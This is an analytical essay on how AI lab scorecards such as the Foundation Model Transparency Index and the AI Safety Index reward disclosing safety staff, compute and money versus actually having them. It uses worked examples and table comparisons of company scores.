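# How AI lab scorecards reward disclosing safety resources and having them

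## Openness about safety resources and the amount of them

An AI lab scorecard is a published comparison of companies that develop advanced AI systems. Its makers list the practices they expect of a responsible developer, gather evidence on each company and turn that evidence into points or grades. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (FMTI; Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an academic index led from Stanford, scored 13 developers on 100 items of disclosure. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts gives nine companies letter grades on matters ranging from risk testing to the treatment of whistleblowers.

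Most readers of these scorecards deal with AI companies from outside. Wan and colleagues name policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors. The general press also reports the grades, and people use them to argue about regulation. Fortune (2025) covered poor marks in the AI Safety Index and quoted Max Tegmark, the institute's president, who complained that a new sandwich shop needs a health inspector's approval before it opens, while a company needs no approval to release superintelligence.

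Few of these readers can look inside a developer, and the scorers seldom can either. The Future of Life Institute works mainly from documents the companies publish, supplemented by a survey that five of the nine companies answered in 2026. It acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A grade based on these sources reflects both what a company does and how much it discloses. This matters most for resources, because they have a size that a developer can publish or keep private.

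### What counts as a safety resource

Safety resources are the staff, computing power and money that a developer devotes to making its AI systems safe, and none of these is simple to count.

A headcount of safety staff gives a researcher who spends one day a week on safety the same weight as one who works on nothing else. Counting full-time equivalents (FTE), where two half-time workers make one, corrects this, but only if the developer knows how its staff divide their time.

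Computing power, or compute, is harder to classify. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that starts by giving 50 percent of its chips to capability research (which makes models stronger), 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to paying customers. Gan acknowledges that outsiders have trouble telling safety research from capability research in a real lab, and that genuine safety research can also make models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs regularly publish audited breakdowns of their compute. They would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety, though they admit that they cannot give a crisp definition.

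Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to make a similar choice when it published figures on its safety compute in September 2026. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety work took about 6 percent of the company's AI research compute in a sample week in July, and 12 percent of the compute behind research that AI carried out. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and called the figures conservative for that reason. Counting some of that work as safety work would have raised the percentages without changing how the compute was used.

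Some safety compute goes to ongoing monitoring of AI systems rather than to research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported OpenAI's estimate of how much compute its new monitoring uses. In 2023, OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence. The two figures are not comparable as measures of OpenAI's commitment, because they cover different activities and are percentages of different totals.

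Scorecards can measure safety resources by absolute size or by share. A developer with 5,000 technical staff and 1 percent of them on safety has 50 safety staff, while one with 200 technical staff and 10 percent on safety has 20. Absolute size better indicates how much work can get done, while share better indicates the developer's priorities. Absolute size can also grow while the share stays the same. In Gan's scenario, total compute doubles every six months, so a lab that keeps safety research at 5 percent of its compute gives it twice as much after six months without any change in priorities.

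A share also needs a stated denominator. Anthropic's 6 percent for safety research is a share of research compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the sample week in July was typical of that period, safety research took roughly 4 percent of all compute. Dean and Larsen's example disclosure has the same ambiguity. It lists 64 percent of compute for capability research and development, 4 percent for other research and development, and 4 percent for classifiers that monitor for misuse. A reader could call the safety share 4 percent of the total, 8 percent with the classifiers, or about 6 percent of research and development.

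Money is often the least visible of the three resources. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the draft prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale gives no figure for spending on safety research. A company can therefore be open about its compute without disclosing how much money it spends on safety. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but readers can't tell from the prospectus how close Anthropic comes to that share.

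### Two kinds of indicator and a rule for silence

Openness is how much a developer tells outsiders about its safety resources, so a developer with a tiny safety team can still be completely open about it. Amount is how large those resources are, in absolute terms or as a share of the developer's total resources.

Scorecards turn these ideas into items, usually called indicators. A developer meets a disclosure indicator by publishing a fact, whatever the fact is. One indicator in the index by Wan and colleagues, for instance, covers how a developer allocates compute across its teams, and the developer earns the point by answering adequately, regardless of how much compute each team gets. The score on an amount indicator, by contrast, rises with the size of the resource.

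Some items depend on both disclosure and resources. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) grades companies on promises they made to the US government, one of which was to empower their trust and safety teams. The criterion is that the company "empowers an explicitly mentioned" team, so even a team of two hundred would not count if the company never mentioned it. The criterion sets no minimum size, so a team of two could be enough.

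An indicator that measures the amount of safety resources also needs a rule for what to assign when a developer publishes nothing. The rule may assign zero, an average, a range or no score. A scorecard has such a rule even if nobody wrote it down. For example, a scorer who leaves the item blank and averages a company's other items has in effect scored the blank item at that company's own average.

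### Three developers under five rules

In this invented example, three developers, A, B and C, are each publicly known to employ 1,000 technical staff. A has 20 people working on safety and discloses that number. B has 150 and C has 10, but neither discloses it. The amount score is the safety share of technical staff divided by a target of 20 percent. The target is arbitrary, and changing it would change the scores but not the order of the true amounts. A's share is 2 percent, so its amount score is 0.10.

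| Scoring rule | A: 20 staff, published | B: 150 staff, silent | C: 10 staff, silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True amount, if outsiders could see it | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Amount, with silence as zero | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Half disclosure, half amount, with silence as zero | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount, with silence filled in by the true average of 6 percent | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

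B scores above C in only one row, the one that no outsider could calculate. A rule that uses only published facts must give B and C the same score, because their public records are identical. Each shows 1,000 technical staff and nothing about safety. Changing the weights would not separate them, and neither would replacing the formula with a panel of experts who have read only what the companies published. To rank B above C, a scorer needs evidence from another source, such as a leak, an audit or a confidential survey.

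Real companies differ in more ways than B and C do, and 150 safety researchers would normally show up in papers and job advertisements. Even so, the Future of Life Institute lists among the limitations of its index that graders struggle to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation, because companies control what they disclose. The 2026 edition shows how easily the two can be confused. It finds "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which did not return the survey, and advises the company to build a substantial one. The panel may well be right about xAI, but missing evidence alone would fit B as well as C, and the advice makes sense only for C.

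Safety testing raises the same uncertainty on a larger scale. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found no safety disclosure for 813 of them. The companies may have tested some of those 813 carefully in private and others not at all, and the count doesn't show how many.

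The choice of rule can change only A's position. Suppose a scorecard that grades only amount assumes that a silent developer has some fixed share of its staff on safety. A finishes ahead of both rivals if the assumed share is below 2 percent and behind both if it is above 2 percent, even though no developer's staffing has changed. The zero rule therefore ranks A above B, whose team is more than seven times as large, while the 6 percent rule ranks A below C, whose team is half the size of A's. The true order from largest to smallest is B, A, C, but no rule based on published facts can reproduce it, because such a rule must give B and C the same score.

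Filling in an average for undisclosed figures also penalizes some developers for disclosing. A published its figure and scored 0.10, but it would have scored 0.30 by withholding it. Any developer below the assumed average would likewise score higher by withholding its figure, while B, well above the average, would score higher by disclosing. How developers respond to such incentives is a separate question. In practice, a scorer working from published figures would not know that the true average is 6 percent. The only published figure is A's 2 percent, and using that as the average would give all three developers a score of 0.10.

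Under the half-and-half rule, A's 0.55 consists of 0.50 for publishing the number of its safety staff and 0.05 for the 20 people. A single sentence of disclosure therefore earns as many points as 200 safety staff, while doubling A's safety team would add only 0.05. Better information about B would not correct the order. If a leak revealed B's 150 people and the scorer accepted the figure but still gave B nothing for disclosure, B would score 0.375 and remain behind A. An open developer with few safety staff can thus beat a silent one with many for two separate reasons. The scorer may be unable to see the silent developer's staff, or may have decided that openness itself deserves points.

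Instead of guessing, a scorecard could show the amount scores for B and C as ranges from 0 to 1, or leave them out. Both options are accurate, but neither gives readers a ranking, which is usually what they want.

### Why a scorecard might reward openness for its own sake

Ranking A first is a mistake if the score is presented as a measure of the amount of safety resources a developer has. There are decent reasons to want developers to tell the public more, though, and the ranking may not be a mistake if that is the aim.

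One benefit of disclosure is that outsiders can use a published number. A's critics can say that 20 people in 1,000 is too few, and A's managers have to answer them. B's critics and defenders have no number to cite. Gan's paper shows how an outsider can use even partial disclosure. His model asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends partly on how much compute research already takes, and it changes once that share reaches about 64 percent. Gan compares that figure with the 2026 accounts of a frontier lab, where 73 percent or more of the money spent on compute went to something other than serving paying customers. Based on those accounts, the extra compute should come from capability research. This conclusion depends on the model being right, but Gan could not have applied the model to a real company without the accounts.

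In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic argues that "the public needs more information" while the world considers slowing frontier development, and it offers compute allocation as one of three measurements to publish. Anthropic is an interested party, since it picked the measurements and the sample week. Its plan to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company would partly address that concern.

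Openness also lets readers track a developer's safety resources over time. Readers can conclude little from a single report that A has 20 safety staff, but if the next year's figure is 12, they can see that the team has shrunk. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable between editions so that it can follow each company's practices, and Wan and colleagues hold that an index becomes valuable through repeated editions. Dean and Larsen suggest a compute report every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor and published through a channel with penalties for misreporting. If a developer discloses nothing, a cut to its safety team could go unnoticed.

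A scorer can check whether a company published a figure by looking for it. It is much harder to check whether the figure is true, or whether another lab would have counted the same people. A measure of disclosure can therefore be more reliable than a measure of amount, even when readers care more about the amount.

However, publishing a headcount makes AI systems safer only later, and only if somebody uses the information. A can disclose the size of its small team for years without enlarging it. Candour may also have drawbacks, and Wan and colleagues consider it an open question when transparency conflicts with other values. A scorecard's makers have to weigh this delayed and uncertain benefit against the 130 additional people B has working on safety. If they choose openness, A deserves first place in a table of transparency, but if the same table is headed "safety", most readers would think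 that A puts more into safety than B does.

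## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) grades openness almost entirely. It scores companies on what they publish about building foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. A group led from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has published three editions since October 2023. The group presents the index as a measure of transparency and doesn't claim to measure safety.

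### How a company earns its points

Every edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point, with no partial credit. Each indicator has a name, a short definition and notes on what an adequate answer contains. In 2025 the team also gave companies a sample answer for each one.

In the second edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a company earned a point for stating how much data it had used to build its model, to at least one significant figure. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), that edition's report on IBM's Granite model, shows that IBM disclosed 2.5 trillion tokens (the words and fragments of words that a language model processes) and earned the point, as it would have if the figure had been 25 billion.

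Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. A company's score is the number of points it earns, so disclosing how much water a training run used counts as much as publishing the results of a risk evaluation.

For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies for a report covering all 100 indicators, and seven sent one. The team wrote reports for six others, using the companies' websites, technical documents, research papers and submissions to regulators. It also ran an AI agent over the same sources. The agent found extra information on 8 to 17 indicators per company, but people had to check whether it was relevant.

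Two members of the team then independently scored every company on every indicator. Wan and colleagues report that the two scorers agreed in 89.4 percent of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to first respond. Companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators at this stage, which raised the average score by 9.71 points.

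The team accepts only what companies themselves disclose. It excludes press reports because they could bias the results and the company may not have confirmed them. In the three-developer example above, a leak about B's 150 safety staff would earn B no points.

A company scores zero on an indicator if it doesn't disclose the information, even if it explains its refusal. Anthropic, for example, responded to 27 of the 100 indicators with the same statement that the information was proprietary. A company that doesn't have the information can still earn the point. If it rents its computing power and only the cloud provider knows how much energy a training run used, for instance, it can say so and name the provider. The index's team will also generally award the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the contract.

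Whether a company that sends no report gets a score depends on how important the team considers it. The team scored xAI and five others without a report because it judged them too significant to leave out, and xAI shares last place. Ten of the 23 companies received no score and don't appear in the ranking, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, which had declined to take part.

### Three editions and an uncertain decline

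| Edition | Companies scored | Main evidence | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public information gathered by the team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports written by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven reports by companies, six by the team | 41 | 95 |

IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score in the history of the index. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, followed with 72 and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs with 66. The best-known developers were much further down, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. Midjourney and xAI shared last place with 14. (Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only the higher figures reproduce their published average of 40.69.)

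Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced these results, but the fall from 58 to 41 is weaker evidence for the title than it seems, because the two averages come from different tests. In 2025 the team kept only 9 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and produced the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. It deliberately made some indicators harder. For example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of what its model could do, even one as vague as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development.

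The companies also changed. Based on published scores, the nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of roughly 6 points, while the overall average fell by 17. Most of the remaining difference comes from turnover. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the five companies that dropped out after 2024 had averaged more than 60. Individual scores among the nine moved much more in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

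Third, companies became less likely to write their own reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30 percent in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the Index team wrote them in 2025.

Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens and gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025. Mistral became less open partly because anyone could download its earlier flagship model but not its 2025 flagship. These cases support the claim of a decline, but the averages can't show how large it was.

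The December 2025 edition is the latest on the project's page. Citations dated 2026 refer to the same edition, because the paper by Wan and colleagues appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that year.

### The indicators closest to safety resources

None of the 100 indicator definitions in the 2025 edition covers how many people work on safety or how much a developer spends on it. Three indicators come closest.

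| Indicator | Definition | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal compute allocation | How does the developer divide its compute among the teams "building and working to release the model"? | DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Organization chart | "How are employees developing and deploying the model organized internally?" | AI21 Labs, IBM, Writer |
| Model cost | "What is the cost of building the model?" | IBM, Writer |

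The point for compute allocation doesn't depend on how much compute any team gets. A developer that publishes a full breakdown can earn the point even if safety gets half a percent of its compute, while one that gives safety 30 percent but publishes no breakdown doesn't earn it.

The definition doesn't single out safety either, so a reader learns the safety share only if the developer counts safety among the teams "building and working to release the model". Much safety work may not fit that description, because research on aligning future systems isn't tied to a particular model and monitoring for misuse mostly happens after release. A developer could fund a lot of both and still accurately describe its allocation for one model without mentioning them.

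Anthropic earned none of the nine compute points in 2025. The safety figures it published in September 2026 might not satisfy the indicator for compute allocation, because they give the share of the company's research compute that went to safety work, not how compute was divided among the teams behind a model. They are still more informative about safety resources than a breakdown that satisfies the indicator but omits safety.

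Wan and colleagues compared their results with compute estimates by the research organisation Epoch and found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least about it.

The organization chart could at least show that a safety team exists and whom it reports to. However, the definition covers how employees are organized, but not how many work on each team. Wan and colleagues give the chart as an example of information that companies are unlikely to have published already. All three companies that earned the point had written their own reports.

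Wan and colleagues quote the actual figures for only one of the three, model cost. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trial runs to find good training settings, $2 million for the final run of the main training stage, and $2 million for the training and experiments that followed. Writer reported a total of $7 million to $8 million, with $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development.

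Neither company lists safety as a separate cost. IBM's last $2 million may include training the model to refuse harmful requests, but the total doesn't show how much was spent on that. A developer would earn the same one point whether it doubled its spending on such work or cut the work entirely, as long as it reported the resulting model cost.

The three indicators are together worth 3 points out of 100. IBM and Writer earned all three, DeepSeek and AI21 Labs earned one each, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned none. These scores don't show how large the companies' safety teams are.

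Other indicators do require some safety work, because a company can't publish the results of a risk evaluation unless someone has carried one out. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated the risks of their models before release and reported the results at release. Of these, all but AI21 Labs also published evaluations of how well their protective measures worked. These points are therefore evidence that a company has put some resources into safety, though the amount may be small. IBM earned the risk evaluation point by listing seven scores from a single test framework, for categories such as deception and violence, and would have earned the same point if a hundred people had tested its model for months.

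### Earning a point by reporting none

The 2024 edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), shows what happens when the true amount is zero. It included indicators on data labour, the work of people who create material for training AI models. One indicator was whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for this work.

Much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58 came from new information that companies disclosed in 2024. Most of this information concerned three areas: the human labour used to create training data, the compute used for training, and the rules for users. Several companies reported that they didn't use human labour to create training data. Such a company has no wages to disclose, so stating this counts as a complete answer. In 2023, when the team worked from public documents, a company with the same practice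 could have earned nothing because it had never mentioned it.

One indicator in the 2025 index covers which data from a company's own products it uses to train its model. IBM earned the point, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, by explaining that it doesn't collect customers' prompts from its watsonx platform to train Granite. IBM earned every point in the group of indicators on resources, including one for how a company tells users that it trains on their data, although a company that uses no such data has nothing to tell them.

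The index's makers had explained this rule after the first edition, in correspondence with Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, who wrote a long criticism called *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023). The makers said a developer would earn points for disclosing that it neither stored nor sold user data. EleutherAI, the open-source AI research group that published the criticism, objected that this penalises developers who never thought to deny something. BLOOM-Z, a model from an open research collaboration, lost seven points on questions about user data that in the critics' view didn't apply to it. Another indicator at the time covered government inquiries about a model, and a developer that had received none but hadn't said so got zero.

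If the index had an indicator for the number of safety staff, a developer could earn the point under the same rule by stating that it has none, just as it could by reporting 150. Having no safety staff is the worst answer a developer could give, whereas a developer that truthfully reports using no data labour has no such workers to underpay.

This is a consistent way to score openness, and the point would mislead only readers who took it as a sign that the developer invests in safety.

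### Effort, gaming and high scores

The index has never equated a high score with good conduct. In a passage quoted by EleutherAI, the paper on the first edition states that "transparency does not equate to responsibility", and that organisations often keep their bad practices unless the public or the government puts pressure on them. The paper, later published in a journal as Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also warns that companies can turn transparency into a game in which sharing valuable information isn't necessarily the aim, and that some might use it to avoid closer scrutiny.

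The 2025 results add a more practical reason for caution. Scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. A company preparing its own report can disclose information it has never published, which outsiders couldn't have found. On 59 percent of the indicators about resources, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

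Companies without their own reports may be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that a company can meet only by releasing something publicly, such as its model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or its terms of use. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. The second group scored about a quarter lower on these indicators but more than half lower overall. Secrecy seems to explain part of the overall gap, and effort probably explains much of the rest.

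Anthropic is a partial exception. It didn't write a report in 2025, but it discussed its draft scores extensively with the team, and it scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote one.

Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the sample answers that the team supplied, but that alone doesn't show that IBM was gaming the index. Following a template also makes companies' answers easier to compare, and IBM's answers had content. It published its costs and earned six points that no other company did.

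In the 2025 ranking, the start-ups Writer and AI21 Labs came second and third, far ahead of Google, Amazon and Meta, which could easily afford to write better reports. This contradicts EleutherAI's 2023 prediction that the index would become a mostly "pay-to-win game", in which large companies would hire people to write documentation for each item and small ones would fall behind. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much a company prioritizes transparency. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may want more information before they build a product on somebody else's model.

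The index can also lead companies to disclose information they would otherwise have withheld. The study of White House commitments described earlier found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their model weights from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies earned the point for describing such measures. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to new disclosures that companies made for the index. Outsiders learned more about these companies' security as a result, but they can't tell from the points whether any company improved its security or spent more on it.

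### EleutherAI's objection to rewarding practices

EleutherAI's main criticism was that the index didn't measure transparency properly. The critics argued that some indicators rewarded companies for having terms of service, taking steps against harm or evaluating a model's trustworthiness. They agreed that these were worth assessing but denied that they were transparency. They wrote that a gun company doesn't become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries.

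They also thought the index gave too little weight to what researchers normally mean by transparency, which is releasing a model, its training data and its evaluation procedures. They estimated that a project that concentrated on these could score as low as 30 percent. GPT-4 scored 48 percent, although OpenAI had revealed nothing of substance about how it built the model. The critics weren't neutral, as they disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. Their comparison with GPT-4 is still fair, because it rests on published scores.

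The makers replied, again in correspondence, that releasing a model's weights earned a developer points on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never released, had earned five of the six. The makers were right that an open developer would receive those points, but their reply didn't show that the index distinguished open developers from closed ones.

Several changes in the 2025 edition address these complaints. The team now scores only companies, so research projects no longer lose points on questions meant for commercial services. It also dropped the indicator on government inquiries. Companies that say their evaluations are reproducible must now release the code and prompts needed to repeat them. OpenAI received half the points for basic information about its model in 2023 and none in the corresponding group in 2025. Nathan Lambert, the lead author of the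 criticism, was one of three outside researchers who reviewed the new indicators, although that doesn't mean he endorsed the result.

However, releasing the weights still directly earns only one point, and some indicators that involve a practice remain. These include whether the developer has an internal or external body that reviews core issues before a model's release, and whether it runs a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. A company that has neither can't meet these indicators just by disclosing that fact, whereas disclosure alone could satisfy an indicator on compute allocation.

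To earn the point for a bug bounty, a company had to have one and publish its details. OpenAI earned the point by describing its scheme in detail. Anthropic also had a scheme but did not earn it because it hadn't disclosed key terms.

EleutherAI objects that indicators rewarding a company's practices distort a measure of openness. For learning about safety, these indicators are among the more useful ones in the index, because a company has to do something to earn them. Readers can't see this in the total score, because setting up a review body and naming a cloud provider can each add one point. The team publishes its score for every indicator, so a careful reader can separate the two kinds of point, but a newspaper table that lists only totals, such as 95 for IBM and 46 for Anthropic, combines them.

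## How the AI Safety Index combines openness and practice in one grade

The AI Safety Index deliberately combines openness and practice in one letter grade. The Future of Life Institute wants the index to foster transparency and promote robust safety practices, and it hopes that a public comparison will push companies to improve. News readers may notice only the aim of promoting safety practices. For example, AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) introduced the results as a "semiannual safety ranking".

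### Nine companies, 37 indicators and seven reviewers

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index came out in July 2026 and is the fourth since November 2024. The Future of Life Institute's home page lists no later edition.

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports and the results of outside safety tests, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. They then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven outside experts on AI and its governance, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford.

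Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise, from A to F, against a written description of what each letter means. According to the Future of Life Institute, the indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so one reviewer could base a grade mostly on an indicator that another considered minor. The institute converted the letters to points, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

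| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
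| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

(The institute gives OpenAI a C in its results table and a C+ in the accompanying text. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the C fits the way it rounds the other scores.)

Every domain counts equally toward the overall score, however many indicators it has. Information Sharing has ten of the 37 indicators and Existential Safety has four, but each domain determines a sixth of the score.

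### What the indicators reward

| What raises the grade | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| Openness | Publishing the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to its model); publishing a specification of how the model should behave; answering the institute's own survey |
| Practice or outcomes | Results on safety benchmarks; testing by outsiders before release; watermarks on AI-generated content |
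| Both | Explaining how evaluators drew out a model's dangerous capabilities; published safety frameworks; published safety research |

Anthropic is the only company that publishes both its system prompt and its behaviour specification. OpenAI publishes a specification, xAI has released some system prompts, and the other six publish neither. These criteria are close to the disclosure indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, although AI Safety Index reviewers may also judge what the documents contain.

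A benchmark result depends much less on what a company chooses to say, because outsiders can run the test themselves. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, for instance, combines five tests, covering areas such as discrimination and resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Alibaba Cloud's model scored 0.98 out of 1, the best of the eight models tested, although the company has published no safety framework and didn't answer the survey.

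The indicator on elicitation is harder to classify as a measure of openness or practice. Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools, letting it try many times or testing a version trained not to refuse. Without it, a dangerous model can look harmless. The Future of Life Institute defines the indicator as how clearly a company explains its strategy, but justifies it by the value of an approach that is "comprehensive, transparent, and well-resourced". Meta reported giving its model up to 30 attempts at each challenge in one hacking test. Reviewers can learn something about Meta's effort as well as its candour from that detail, but they couldn't see the same effort at a company that kept it private.

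Information Sharing isn't purely about openness either. It includes whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whether it has endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence for now, and how it lobbies on safety laws. These are separate from openness, because a company could refuse to sign either document and oppose every safety bill while being completely open about doing so.

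### The scores without Information Sharing

Leaving out Information Sharing is a simple way to test how much openness matters. The last two columns below show averages of the published domain letter grades, converted to points.

| Company | Published score | Six letters averaged (author's arithmetic) | Without Information Sharing (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
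| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

These figures are rough because the institute seems to round its letter grades down. Anthropic's 2.66 appears as a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). All nine averages of the six letter grades are therefore below the published scores. Rounding also explains why Alibaba Cloud overtakes Z.ai, since Alibaba Cloud is already ahead before Information Sharing is removed.

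Calculating from the published scores avoids most of this error. Anthropic's 2.66 average across six domains totals 15.96 points. If scores are rounded down to letter grades, its B+ for Information Sharing represents a score between 3.3 and 3.7, which leaves an average of 2.45 to 2.53 for the other five domains. The same calculation gives OpenAI 2.14 to 2.20, Google DeepMind 1.81 to 1.87 and Meta 1.24 to 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are too close to rank.

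The order of the top four stays the same under both methods, and would also stay the same if any other single domain were left out. This is because, in every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. The result would mean more if openness affected only the Information Sharing grade, but the evidence suggests that it affects grades in other domains too.

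### How openness affects the other five domains

The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Respondents took all five places partly by luck, since Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, and companies with better practices may be more willing to answer. But answering can also raise a company's grade in two ways. It counts under Information Sharing, and it gives reviewers evidence they can use in other domains, such as how long outside testers had access to a model.

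xAI didn't answer for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Its silence can't explain the whole fall. Reviewers also cited reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of real people, including minors.

The Risk Assessment domain relies heavily on model cards, which companies publish about new models. The institute says the domain covers assessments that companies have carried out, not promises. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the evidence sheets read "Not Mentioned" for all five kinds of dangerous capability, from help with biological weapons to manipulation. All three received an F, which the grading scale describes as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". The sheets don't establish that the harm is uncontrolled, though the reviewers could argue that an assessment nobody outside the company can read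 isn't credible.

Z.ai told the institute in the survey that it commissioned no outside testing before release, but it still received an F, as did the companies that hadn't replied. For the other three, the sheets record no public mention of such testing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by contrast, can award a point for an honest "none".

The Future of Life Institute also infers absence from silence in its findings on human uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. It concludes that no company conducts these trials for the flagship models it reviewed. Anthropic's own account of its testing supports this for Claude Opus 4.7, but for the other eight models, the only evidence is that the companies' documents don't mention a trial. The conclusion may still be right, because a company that had paid for a trial and got a reassuring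 result would have good reason to publish it.

Disclosure can hurt a company too. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its staff had used the model widely, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. The evidence sheets don't include this timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and neither received the recommendation. If they do the same as OpenAI, they avoided the criticism by not disclosing the practice. OpenAI still leads Risk Assessment, so the disclosure can't have hurt it much.

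The Safety Frameworks domain assesses published documents on managing severe risks, using criteria that the research organisation SaferAI developed. xAI has published such a document and received a D, even though the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and reviewers considered the document's thresholds "effectively non-binding". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework and received a D-, after a small raise for having dedicated safety teams. A company with a weak document therefore scored slightly higher than two with known safety teams but no document. That order is defensible in a domain about frameworks, but a reader interested in safety resources might prefer the reverse. The institute mentions the teams in explaining the raise but does not give their size.

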